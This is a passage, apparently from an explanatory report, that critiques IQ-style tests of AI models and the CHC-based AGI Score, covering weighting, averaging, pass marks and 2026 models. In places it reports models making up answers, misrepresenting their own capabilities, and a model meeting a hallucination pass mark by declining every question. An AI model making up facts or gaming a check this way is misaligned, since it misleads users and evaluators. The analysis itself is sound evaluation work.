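The IQs do not follow from the scores. The standard formula keeps test-takers in the order of their raw scores, but GPT-5's IQ is 21 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, even though GPT-5 has higher judge scores on all four abilities and a higher exact-match average. Reddy may have left out the 20% of Gemini's answers that were invalid, which would raise its average judge score from 62% to about 78%, just above GPT-5's 76%. But Claude 3 Opus has an IQ of 85, even though all its answers were valid and its average of 77% is also slightly above GPT-5's.

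The four models with almost no invalid answers have IQs of exactly 85, 100, 115 and 115, which are the human mean and the scores one standard deviation below and above it. Each model's IQ is also the same under both methods. Two different calculations would rarely agree to the decimal, so these values look assigned rather than calculated. Reddy does not give the human mean and standard deviation that the standard formula requires.

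The knowledge scores have a more serious fault. Every model scored 100% by exact match on comprehension-knowledge (Gc), but the judge scored the same answers between 25% and 62%. An answer that matches the correct one word for word is correct, so an accurate judge should have given them all full marks, as the judge in *SanSi* did. In Reddy's own example, by contrast, a long, correct answer about the capital of France gets 0 by exact match and 1 from the judge. If the models wrote such answers to the knowledge questions, their exact-match scores should have been near zero. His abstract reports near-zero exact-match scores in one sentence and 100% in the next.

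The fault is probably that the marking program accepted anything as a match on the knowledge items. Reddy lists results for eight of the nine models, and their judge scores for knowledge add up to 3.37. He reports an average of 0.374, which is 3.37 divided by nine, so the ninth model must have scored zero with the judge. The same holds for the other three abilities, so this model apparently gave no usable answers at all. Yet the exact-match average for knowledge is 1.000, which means the ninth model must also have scored 100%.

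Reddy treats the perfect scores as evidence against human tests. He calculates the probability that eight models would all get 50 items right by chance as about 1 in 10¹²⁰, assuming each model has a 50% chance on each item. But capable models could all answer 50 easy questions correctly, and this kind of calculation cannot distinguish that from a marking error.

The fault also accounts for much of the low correlation. The two kinds of marks correlate at 0.69 within fluid reasoning, 0.36 within quantitative knowledge, and 0.33 within reading and writing. The correlation is undefined within knowledge because every exact-match mark there is the same. Combining the means, standard deviations and correlations that Reddy reports for the four abilities reproduces his overall figure of 0.175. Leaving out the knowledge items raises it to about 0.47.

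Under the printed instructions, the judge gives an incorrect answer 1.0, the same mark as a correct one, and a partly correct answer 0.5. This may be a misprint, since many reported scores are close to zero, but a reader cannot be sure which version the judge received. Nine models are also too few for item response theory, and an item that every model passes has no finite difficulty, so the program had to rely on limits that Reddy set in advance.

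The study gives useful evidence that exact match is a poor way to mark free answers. GPT-5 scored 97% on quantitative items when the judge marked them and 28% by exact match, and a large gap is expected when a model explains its answers. But these results do not support the wider conclusion, because they do not test whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Two marking methods can disagree about a spelling test or a driving theory test as easily as about a CHC item, and the disagreement means only that at least one method is wrong.

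### Models on the Wechsler scale

A study from a year earlier used a better marking method. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models an adapted Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used clinical intelligence test for adults. One of two clinical psychologists marked each answer, and both reviewed the ambiguous ones. The researchers converted the scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They did not calculate a full IQ, because that requires a score for processing speed. The table shows the scores for four of the models, with percentiles in brackets.

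| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Gemini Nano | 89 (23) | 95 (37) | not tested |

Of the ten models, eight scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and nine at or above the 99.5th for working memory. Of the six that could process images, five scored below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, scoring at the 50th percentile on balancing scales and the 25th on matrices, but it scored at only the 0.1st on spotting what was missing from a picture.

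These results are now mainly of historical interest. In their 2026 follow-up, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used new matrices-style puzzles with five options each. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 29% of them, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%. The researchers scaled the new test using models' performance, so its scores show how much models have improved but don't give human percentiles.

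### Ceilings

The working memory results also show that a human test can be too easy to distinguish among the highest scorers. The longest list to be repeated forwards has nine digits, and all ten models repeated it, as do 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29. A model that could repeat a thousand digits would get the same score as a person who could repeat only nine. Even Gemini Nano, the weakest model, repeated all nine, though it could reverse only three digits and failed every item that mixed letters and numbers.

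Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had previously reached the human ceiling, got 12 of 18 items right on the follow-up's multiple-choice version of the forward task, which used lists of up to 1,600 digits. Newer models soon reached the new ceiling too, with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro both getting full marks on all four memory tests. The researchers tried to make the vocabulary test harder by using rarer words, but the models found these about as easy as common ones, and even the oldest model scored 96%. An item that is hard for people may not be hard for a model, and the only way to find out is to test it on models.

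The most recent IQ scores have the same problem. The website TrackingAI, run by the journalist Maxim Lott, tests more than 30 models a week on the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. According to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each solved all 35 puzzles in seven successive tests. TrackingAI converts a perfect score to an IQ of 151, and one mistake would lower it to 148.

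Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* only reports IQs between 85 and 145 to people, so the 151 comes from extending the scale beyond the range the test is meant for. Lott also extended it downwards. In early 2024, some models solved six puzzles and were given an IQ of 64, but each puzzle has six options, so random guessing would also solve about six. The results support only the claim that both 2026 models solved every puzzle. They don't show how the models compare with each other, or with people who also get full marks.

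TrackingAI also has a set of unpublished puzzles, on which models score lower. In 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 got 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. GPT-5.6 Sol has a public score of 145 and, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a private score of 136. Contamination could explain both gaps, but so could harder private puzzles or a different conversion to IQ. Whatever the cause, the private results show that newer models have improved considerably on matrices, and not only by memorising the public test.

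### Choosing the people to compare with

IQ norms differ by age, and a model has no age, so the tester has to choose an age group. Older adults do worse on average on many reasoning and speed tests, so using their norms would give the model a higher IQ for the same answers. The choice of ages 25 to 29 is reasonable for a comparison with young adults, but another group would be equally legitimate and would change the percentiles.

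The comparison group can matter even more when there is no norm table. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a forum post, estimates IQs from the rarity of success in mathematics competitions. About 7,000 of the roughly 4.1 million Americans in each year's age group qualify for one competition, the AIME. That is about one in 600, which corresponds to an IQ of 144, the level the post assigns to OpenAI's o1. But most of those 4.1 million never tried to qualify. If 100,000 had entered, the 7,000 would be the top 7% of entrants, which corresponds to an IQ of about 122. Neither number measures o1's general ability, because both are based on competition mathematics alone.

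### Different test conditions

Using a norm table also assumes that the examinee took the test under the same conditions as the norm sample. In the Wechsler study, the models had the digit lists and arithmetic problems available as text while they answered, whereas people have to work from memory, without pen and paper. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the models an advantage on some tests and that their procedure differed from the one used to produce the norms. Other differences worked against the models. For example, the researchers kept instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied that they could not hear instead of repeating the digits.

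When a model is tested under easier conditions than people were, the error in its IQ score depends on how much those conditions would help people. In the first section's invented example, ten-year-olds average 24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5, so 32 correct gives an IQ of 124. Suppose that letting them keep the questions and their notes in view would raise their average to 30, with the same standard deviation. A model that gets 32 correct under those conditions should then score 100 + 15 × (32 − 30)/5 = 106, but the published table would still give it 124.

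Time limits and supervision also make it hard to compare a model's score with human norms. People have 25 minutes for Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds each, and the limit is part of what makes the test hard for them. A model's speed depends on its hardware and settings, so 25 minutes would not be an equivalent limit for it. The online test is also unsupervised. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes it as suitable for practice and distinguishes it from the society's controlled test, so the IQs it gives are a rough guide even for people.

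The most direct solution is to test people under the model's conditions, as Haznitrama and colleagues did when they let participants see their earlier moves. This gives a fair comparison of averages, but a percentile requires a much larger sample. A model that is better than 90% of people would still have about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of beating everyone in a study of eleven people. Beating all eleven would therefore not show that the model is in the top 1%.

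## Combining the results: how the AGI Score is calculated

The AGI Score combines results on CHC-based tasks into a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the range and skill of an AI system's thinking with those of a well-educated adult, across ten domains worth 10 points each. Each domain is divided into smaller tasks, most of them worth 1 to 4 points, and each task has a rule for earning its points. A grader tests the system, awards the points and adds them up. Each point counts as 1%, so the total runs from 0 to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

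### From tasks to points

The definition is a list of tasks, and anyone may test a system on them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give example questions and often name a dataset with a pass mark. They treat these datasets mainly as supporting evidence, because a fixed set of questions rarely covers a whole ability. A grader can replace an old dataset with a better one without changing the definition.

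The table shows some of the rules and the points that GPT-5 earned under them in 2025.

| Task | Points available | Rule | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | 1 for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology; 2 for top grades in at least two | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Over 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 2 |
| Deduction | 2 | At least 86%, the human level, on the logic test LogiQA 2.0 | 2 |
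| Induction | 4 | Percentile on Raven's matrices, once in words and once in pictures: 0 points below 50, 1 from 50, 2 from 90 | 2 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Made-up answers to under 5% of questions on SimpleQA, without web search | 0 |
| Visual perception | 4 | 2 for proficiency at one of five tasks; 4 for all five | 2 |
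| Visual reasoning | 2 | Proficiency at every kind tested, with over 80% on each of five datasets | 0 |
| Speech recognition | 4 | 2 for human-level accuracy on clean recordings, 2 more for noisy ones | 4 |
| Speed | 10 | 1 for each of ten simple tasks done at least as fast as a well-educated adult's average | 3 |

The science grades come from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The top grade is 5, and physics requires a 5 on two exams. A system with top grades in physics and biology gets full marks for science even without any knowledge of chemistry, because the task is meant to test for a good general knowledge of science.

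For induction, the researchers keep two sets of matrices private and average a system's percentiles on them. A system at the 95th percentile on one set and the 81st on the other averages 88, which earns 1 point. If the second result were the 87th percentile, the average would be 91 and the system would earn 2 points. The grader does this twice, once with the matrices described in words and once with the same matrices shown as pictures.

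Some pass marks are sufficient for the points, while others are only necessary. Over 95% on GSM8K is enough for full marks in arithmetic, provided the system has not memorised the answers and can handle small changes to the questions. For theory of mind, a system must reach the human level on two datasets, but a grader can still withhold the points if the system fails on other stories.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

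Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). They ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which switches between quick answers and longer reasoning.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and Writing Ability | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematical Ability | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2), adaptation (1) |
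| Working Memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds (2), images (3), links between the senses (1) |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 0 | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual Processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), generation (1), reasoning (2), scanning (1) |
| Auditory Processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds (1), voice (1), rhythm (1), music (1) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten tasks (7) |
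| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43 points** |

GPT-4 scores 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 20 points in the first five domains and 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 7 in the last five, for a total of 27. GPT-5 scores 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 = 40 in the first five and 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 17 in the last five, for a total of 57.

Some publications give GPT-5 a score of 58% because the first version of the paper contained an error. Its summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the detailed table listed 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for links between the senses, a total of 4. Hendrycks and colleagues later corrected the score to 57%. By then, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* had announced the higher figure, and other researchers had used it in their calculations.

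GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, partly because it performed better on text and partly because it could process images and sound, which GPT-4 as tested could not. At least 12 of the points depended on images or sound: 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for working memory. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and the remaining point came from general knowledge.

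*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. "Halfway" is accurate as a count of points, but it does not mean that half the work remains. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but think memory storage needs a breakthrough, so the ten points for storage may take much more work than the seven points missing for speed.

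### How much the weights matter

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they want to reward breadth and do not know how important each ability is in an AI system. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the results depend on this choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that such choices make the score less stable than the theory behind it.

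We can calculate the effect of other choices from the published scores. Multiplying GPT-5's points in each domain by ten gives percentages of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which add up to 570. If storage counts for 20%, the other nine domains share the remaining 80%, or about 8.9% each. The total is 570 × 0.089, or about 51%. The same method gives the other results in the table.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
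|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Storage counts for 20% | 24% | 51% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |
| Speed and storage left out | 30% | 67.5% |
| Storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged into one domain | 19% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains | 0% | 0% |

Because every ability has equal weight, the AGI Score depends on how finely a researcher divides the abilities. The older CHC list treated storage and retrieval as one ability. Under that list, they would share 10 points instead of having 10 each, and GPT-5's score would rise by 4 points. Merging the three domains of acquired knowledge, where GPT-5 does best, would lower its score by 10 points.

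More generally, if each domain can have any weight between 5% and 15%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5%, with the highest weights on its weakest domains, to 70.5%, with the highest weights on its strongest. Whether GPT-5 has passed the halfway mark therefore depends on the weights. No choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 has at least as many points in every domain, although the two would tie if only storage, retrieval and speed counted.

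*From Checklists to Clusters* objects that equal weighting treats very different failures as equivalent. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for storage gets 9 points from those two domains, and so does a system with 90% for knowledge and 0% for speed. A system that cannot retain anything new seems to lack something essential to general intelligence, while a slow system may only need more time. This is a good reason to give storage more weight, but it doesn't establish how much more.

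The weights within domains raise the same difficulty. Planning a trip around a set of flight connections earns 1 point, and so does drawing rough circles quickly with a mouse. Speech recognition earns 4, as much as deduction and theory of mind together. CHC theory offers no basis for these proportions, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain only a few of them. For example, they give images extra weight within working memory because other domains already partly test memory for text and sound.

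### Averages that penalise weak domains

A plain average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn can be misleading. A system could score 90% overall with 0% in memory storage, and the resulting "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten domain scores alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, but this comparison supports a stricter scoring rule better than it supports the plain average they use.

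Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes such a rule. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, p. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

generalised mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the geometric mean replaces the formula: multiply the n scores together and take the nth root. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

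A system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of √(90 × 10) = 30%, and a harmonic mean of 18%. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10%. A system that scores 50% in both domains gets 50% under all of these rules.

Fourati averages the height of the curve over values of p from −1 to 1, rather than choosing a single value, and calls the result the area under the curve. He used the domain scores from the first version of the paper, which give GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%.

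| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly 0, because its storage score is 0 and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with 0.0001%. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would be 39% and the area under the curve would be about 36% instead of 24%. No test result shows which replacement is right, so that difference comes from a technical setting, not from GPT-5's performance.

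For the same reason, a small improvement in a very weak domain raises the stricter measures sharply. Fourati considers a hypothetical later model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for storage. The ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. This may be appropriate if storage limits everything else, but it also means that wrongly scoring one domain as zero can greatly lower the overall score.

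On-the-spot reasoning illustrates this risk. GPT-5 scores 70% in this domain, but Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of its parts, weighted by their points, would be 19%. Almost all of the drop comes from GPT-5's 0 on card sorting, which is worth a single point. Without that task, the same calculation gives 73%. Yet when the cards were presented as text in NeuroCognition, described earlier, GPT-5 sorted them about as well as people did. The marks are therefore not reliable enough for a rule that lets one point lower the domain score this much.

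Fourati argues for the stricter approach partly on psychological grounds. Human abilities depend on one another, and he takes a person's overall intelligence score to reflect consistently adequate ability across them. But human tests don't calculate the total this way. The overall Woodcock-Johnson score, for example, weights eight tests equally, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. This causes fewer problems with people because their scores correlate. Someone with excellent mathematics rarely has no long-term memory at all, whereas GPT-5 has that combination. The unevenness of AI systems is therefore a better argument for penalising weak domains than the practice of psychologists.

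He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set of ARC puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% he cites for it on another difficult reasoning test. These matches are weak evidence, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its makers made it. Fourati also lists the scores of GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, on 17 varied benchmarks. The ordinary average of those scores is 58%, the same as the plain score he considers inflated.

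Those 17 benchmarks show that the averaging rule can change which model comes first. GPT-5.1 has an ordinary average of 58%, against 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the harmonic mean, Claude leads by 17% to 11%. The reversal is mostly due to two benchmarks. On a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. On a test of reading computer screens, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. The screen-reading result reflects a real weakness in GPT-5.1, but the contest result is a small difference on problems that nearly every model failed, so it should not count for much.

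A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum score in every domain, as Chojecki does for memory, retrieval and reasoning in his scale of autonomy. The AGI Score already has a weak version of this at the top of its range. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a system that scores 0 in any domain cannot exceed 90%, and one that reaches 95% must have at least half the points in each. A system with a total of 57% could still have scored 0 in any one domain. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

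The best average depends on the use. The ordinary average is reasonable for someone who needs a system for separate tasks, such as solving equations or transcribing speech, because they are little affected if it is weak elsewhere. The lowest score matters more for a job that requires every ability at once. The ten separate scores serve both purposes, and a reader can calculate any of these totals from them.

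### What the pass marks hide

Pass marks tied to human performance make it easier to combine results from tests of different difficulty, but they discard most of the detail in those results before the total is calculated.

The paper gives GPT-5's points without most of the results behind them, but Khoja and Hiscott published several of those results. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. The pass mark is 80%, so GPT-5 received no points, despite scoring 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. On MindCube, which tests memory for places, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, below the 90% required.

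Near a pass mark, however, a small difference in performance can change the score by several points. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. A later model that reduced this to 6% would still get 0 of the 4 points, while one at 4.9% would get all 4. Such a small difference may be due to chance. If a model's true rate is 5% and a grader asks it 1,000 questions, the measured rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. The model is about as likely to pass as to fail, so chance alone could change its AGI Score by 4 points.

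Requiring a model to pass several tasks together has a similar effect. A model proficient at one of the five visual perception tasks gets 2 points, and no more until it is proficient at all five. Two models can therefore have the same score even though one recognises only still images and the other can also describe videos and spot what is wrong with a picture.

For these reasons, the total is a poor measure of gradual progress, though the marks still have some use. A score may stay the same for a year while a model improves on many tasks, then rise by several points after a minor update. Publishing the underlying result next to each mark, as Khoja and Hiscott did for some tasks, would let readers see how much the model had improved in each case.

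### How much depends on the grader

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give the same system different AGI Scores. They consider their descriptions clear enough for people to grade a system themselves, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. But at least 30 of the 100 points have no numerical pass mark. These include most of the points for storage and all of those for generating images, the naturalness of a synthetic voice, rhythm and musical judgement.

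The paper reports one set of marks for each model and no measure of agreement between graders, so the likely size of any disagreement is unknown. Suppose a second grader changes 3 of 30 one-point marks, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower the total. The two totals would typically differ by about 2 points. A grader who is consistently stricter, for example about what counts as a natural voice, could produce a much larger gap. Small differences between scores from different graders therefore mean little unless both used the same questions and standards.

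A grader also has to choose questions that test the intended ability. One example question for memory of long videos asks who took credit for levitating a character in the film *Wicked*. A model that has read a plot summary could answer from general knowledge without watching the film, and would then get a point for visual working memory. A new or little-known film would be a better test.

Test conditions also affect the score. The rules forbid web search in the tests of common sense and hallucinations but allow it for current affairs. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* (2025) objects that the paper gives no clear principle for which aids are acceptable. For instance, GPT-5 in Auto mode could write out its reasoning, although this also uses the model's skill with language to help with logic. Comparing models with people partly answers the objection, since a person may think before answering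 but cannot search the web during most exams. But a person can also usually make notes, so the comparison does not settle every case. Graders should report the settings and tools they used along with the score.

### What a well-educated adult would score

The definition compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, but the paper does not report an AGI Score for any group of people. The human levels for individual tasks come from different sources, including published studies and exam results. Nobody took all the tasks for the paper, so GPT-5's 57% cannot be compared with a human average or spread of scores.

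The standard also varies by task. For speed, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. For science, it needs the top AP grade, which often puts a student in about the top fifth of test-takers. For full marks in induction, it must score in the top tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a college degree.

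We can calculate people's average score on one task, induction, from its scoring rule. By definition, half of the population used to set the percentiles falls below the 50th and earns 0 points, 40% falls between the 50th and the 90th and earns 1, and 10% falls above the 90th and earns 2. The average is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 points. Induction is scored once with words and once with pictures, so people would average 1.2 of the 4 points, compared with 2 for GPT-5.

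Those 2 points probably came entirely from the matrices described in words. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models did worse than most people on the pictures, which earns 0, and 15 to 40 points better on the descriptions. GPT-5 therefore did better than the average person on this task overall, even though it earned only 50% of the maximum. Well-educated adults would probably average more than 1.2 points, but many would also fall short of 4.

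This weakens the link between the score and the definition. *a bad definition of agi* asks whether the claim is that some AGIs would score 100% or that all would. If many well-educated adults would lose points, a system could match them in every respect without reaching 100%. A perfect score would be good evidence that a system meets the definition, but a lower score would not prove that it doesn't. GPT-5's complete lack of storage is a much clearer sign that it falls short of an adult than its total score of 57%.

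People's scores would also depend on the content of the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. The reading and writing domain includes 3 points for English usage, the science and history tests are American exams, and the current affairs questions ask about the US president and the US economy. A well-educated adult in Brazil or Japan could lose several points for reasons unrelated to intelligence. An AI system trained largely on English text benefits from this content, so its score may overstate how well it works in other languages. M3GIA, which took its questions from native sources in six languages, shows that a broader version is possible.

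The most useful addition to the AGI Score would be a trial in which a few dozen well-educated adults take the whole battery, with the long-term memory tasks spread over several days. If they averaged 80%, for instance, GPT-5's 57% would be about 71% of the human average. The results for each domain would show which pass marks are stricter than the definition requires. Graders could also compare their judgements on the human answers.

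## Applying the pass marks to the systems of 2026

No one seems to have published a full grading of any model later than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed AGI Scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, launched an AI Dashboard in late 2025 that tracks the industry's overall progress towards AGI by this definition, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, but the newsletter gives no AGI Score for any model. Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's text and vision rankings at the time, but each ranking is an average over five benchmarks, not an AGI Score. Fourati also compares later models on other benchmarks instead of grading them.

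OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* gives dozens of test scores for the model, but none comes from the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues name for the domains where GPT-5 lost the most points. Combining results from several models cannot fill the gap, because abilities spread across different systems do not belong to any one of them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which a stronger internal model produced and Astra only formalised and verified.

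Recent evidence can still be compared with individual pass marks. In the table, "not shown" means the evidence discussed here doesn't establish whether the pass mark has been met, although other results may exist.

| Task (points) | Pass mark | Recent evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage (10) | Recall in a new session after 48 hours or a week of other experience | Some systems keep notes and saved state | Not shown |
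| Avoiding hallucinations (4) | Made-up answers to under 5% of SimpleQA questions | In tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses and GPT-6.2 Astra often does | Not shown |
| Visual reasoning (2) | Over 80% on each of five datasets | Models are far below 80% on one of the five | Not met, though the newest models may be missing |
| Spatial navigation memory (1) | Over 80% on VSI-Bench and over 90% on MindCube Tiny | A specialised model got 68.8% and 85.7% | Not met by that model |
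| Other working memory for sounds, images and links between the senses (7) | Mostly a grader's judgement | None | Not shown |
| Speed of reading, writing and arithmetic (3) | At least as fast as a well-educated adult | GPT-4 and GPT-5 already passed | Met |
| Speed on the other seven tasks (7) | The same | Faster computer use, but no comparison with people | Not shown |

### Made-up answers

The best recent evidence on hallucinations comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

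These rates are not directly comparable with the 5% pass mark. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not get right, while the pass mark concerns the share of all questions. The conversion is

made-up answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and guessed on 88% of the rest, so it made up answers to 0.46 × 0.88, or about 40%, of all the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a guessing rate of 59%, would need an accuracy above 91.5% to bring that share below 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon would need about 55% at its lower guessing rate. Gemini 4 Argon would be below 5% at any accuracy because its guessing rate is only 4%.

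Argon would therefore probably earn the four points, but AA-Omniscience has different questions from SimpleQA, and a model may be more cautious on one than on the other. A model could also meet the pass mark by declining every question, since it would then make nothing up, though a grader could still withhold the points from a model with very little knowledge.

OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do this, and the two rates differ by about that factor. The 4.2% rate is therefore weak evidence of a pass, even though it looks low enough, because a model can describe its own tools accurately and still invent other facts, such as a minor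 politician's birthday.

### Vision and working memory

A system must pass all five datasets to earn either of the two points for visual reasoning. One of the five, SpatialViz-Bench, has 1,180 questions about mentally rotating, folding and moving objects. People score about 82%, and current models remain "far lower", according to *SpatialViz-Bench* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figures come from the benchmark's original paper, so they may not include the strongest models of late 2026.

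Astra has clearly improved at another kind of visual task, finding items in screenshots. It scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that poor visual reasoning limits AI agents in complex digital environments. That practical problem has shrunk, but ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test whether a model can fold a cube in its head.

The spatial navigation task belongs to working memory. A system must keep track of where things are in a place it has seen only in a video or a few pictures. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fairly small models trained on a large amount of spatial data reached 68.8% on VSI-Bench and 85.7% on MindCube, where GPT-5 had scored 59.7%. Targeted training evidently helps a great deal, but it also makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that has practised similar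 questions may not be able to find its way around in other settings.

The pass marks for these tasks are close to the human average. People average about 79% on VSI-Bench, where the pass mark is 80%, so a system could match the average person and still not earn the point. On a subset of MindCube, people average about 95%, according to Epoch AI, and the pass mark is 90%.

The other working memory tasks include recognising a voice heard earlier, repeating a sentence in a deeper voice, and the dual n-back test, in which the system watches pictures while listening to sounds and reports when either matches the one two steps before. The pass mark for dual n-back is 85%. OpenAI's launch results for Astra include no test of memory for sounds, so they don't show whether Astra earns these points.

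### Speed

Models passed the text-based speed tasks years ago. One suggested measure of reading speed is the delay before a model starts to answer a 100,000-token prompt. A prompt of that length is about 75,000 words, which would take a person five hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The remaining tasks mostly involve images, sounds or a mouse, and the recent evidence on them compares models with each other. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The gain is large, but OpenAI gives no human times, and the battery includes much shorter actions, such as closing all the tabs in a browser window. *Vision Evals*, a comparison of 68 vision models by the software company Roboflow, lists times from about 1 to 35 seconds per image among the lowest-ranked models. People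 can name the colour of an image in under a second, although Roboflow's tasks are harder than naming a colour.

OpenAI also offers a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast for twice the price. A model just below the human average on a speed task might therefore pass if the grader paid more.

### Storage and the argument about "capability contortions"

The ten points for long-term storage are the largest group in doubt. In each task, a tester shows the system something new, gives it two days' or a week's worth of other experience, then opens a new session and asks about the earlier material. Four points are for linking things, such as a face with a name, a cipher's name with its steps, or a user with a preference for the Oxford comma. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations. The last three are for exact recall of things like a phone number, a limerick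 or a circuit diagram. For a list of 10 to 20 words, the system must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names must have been on the list.

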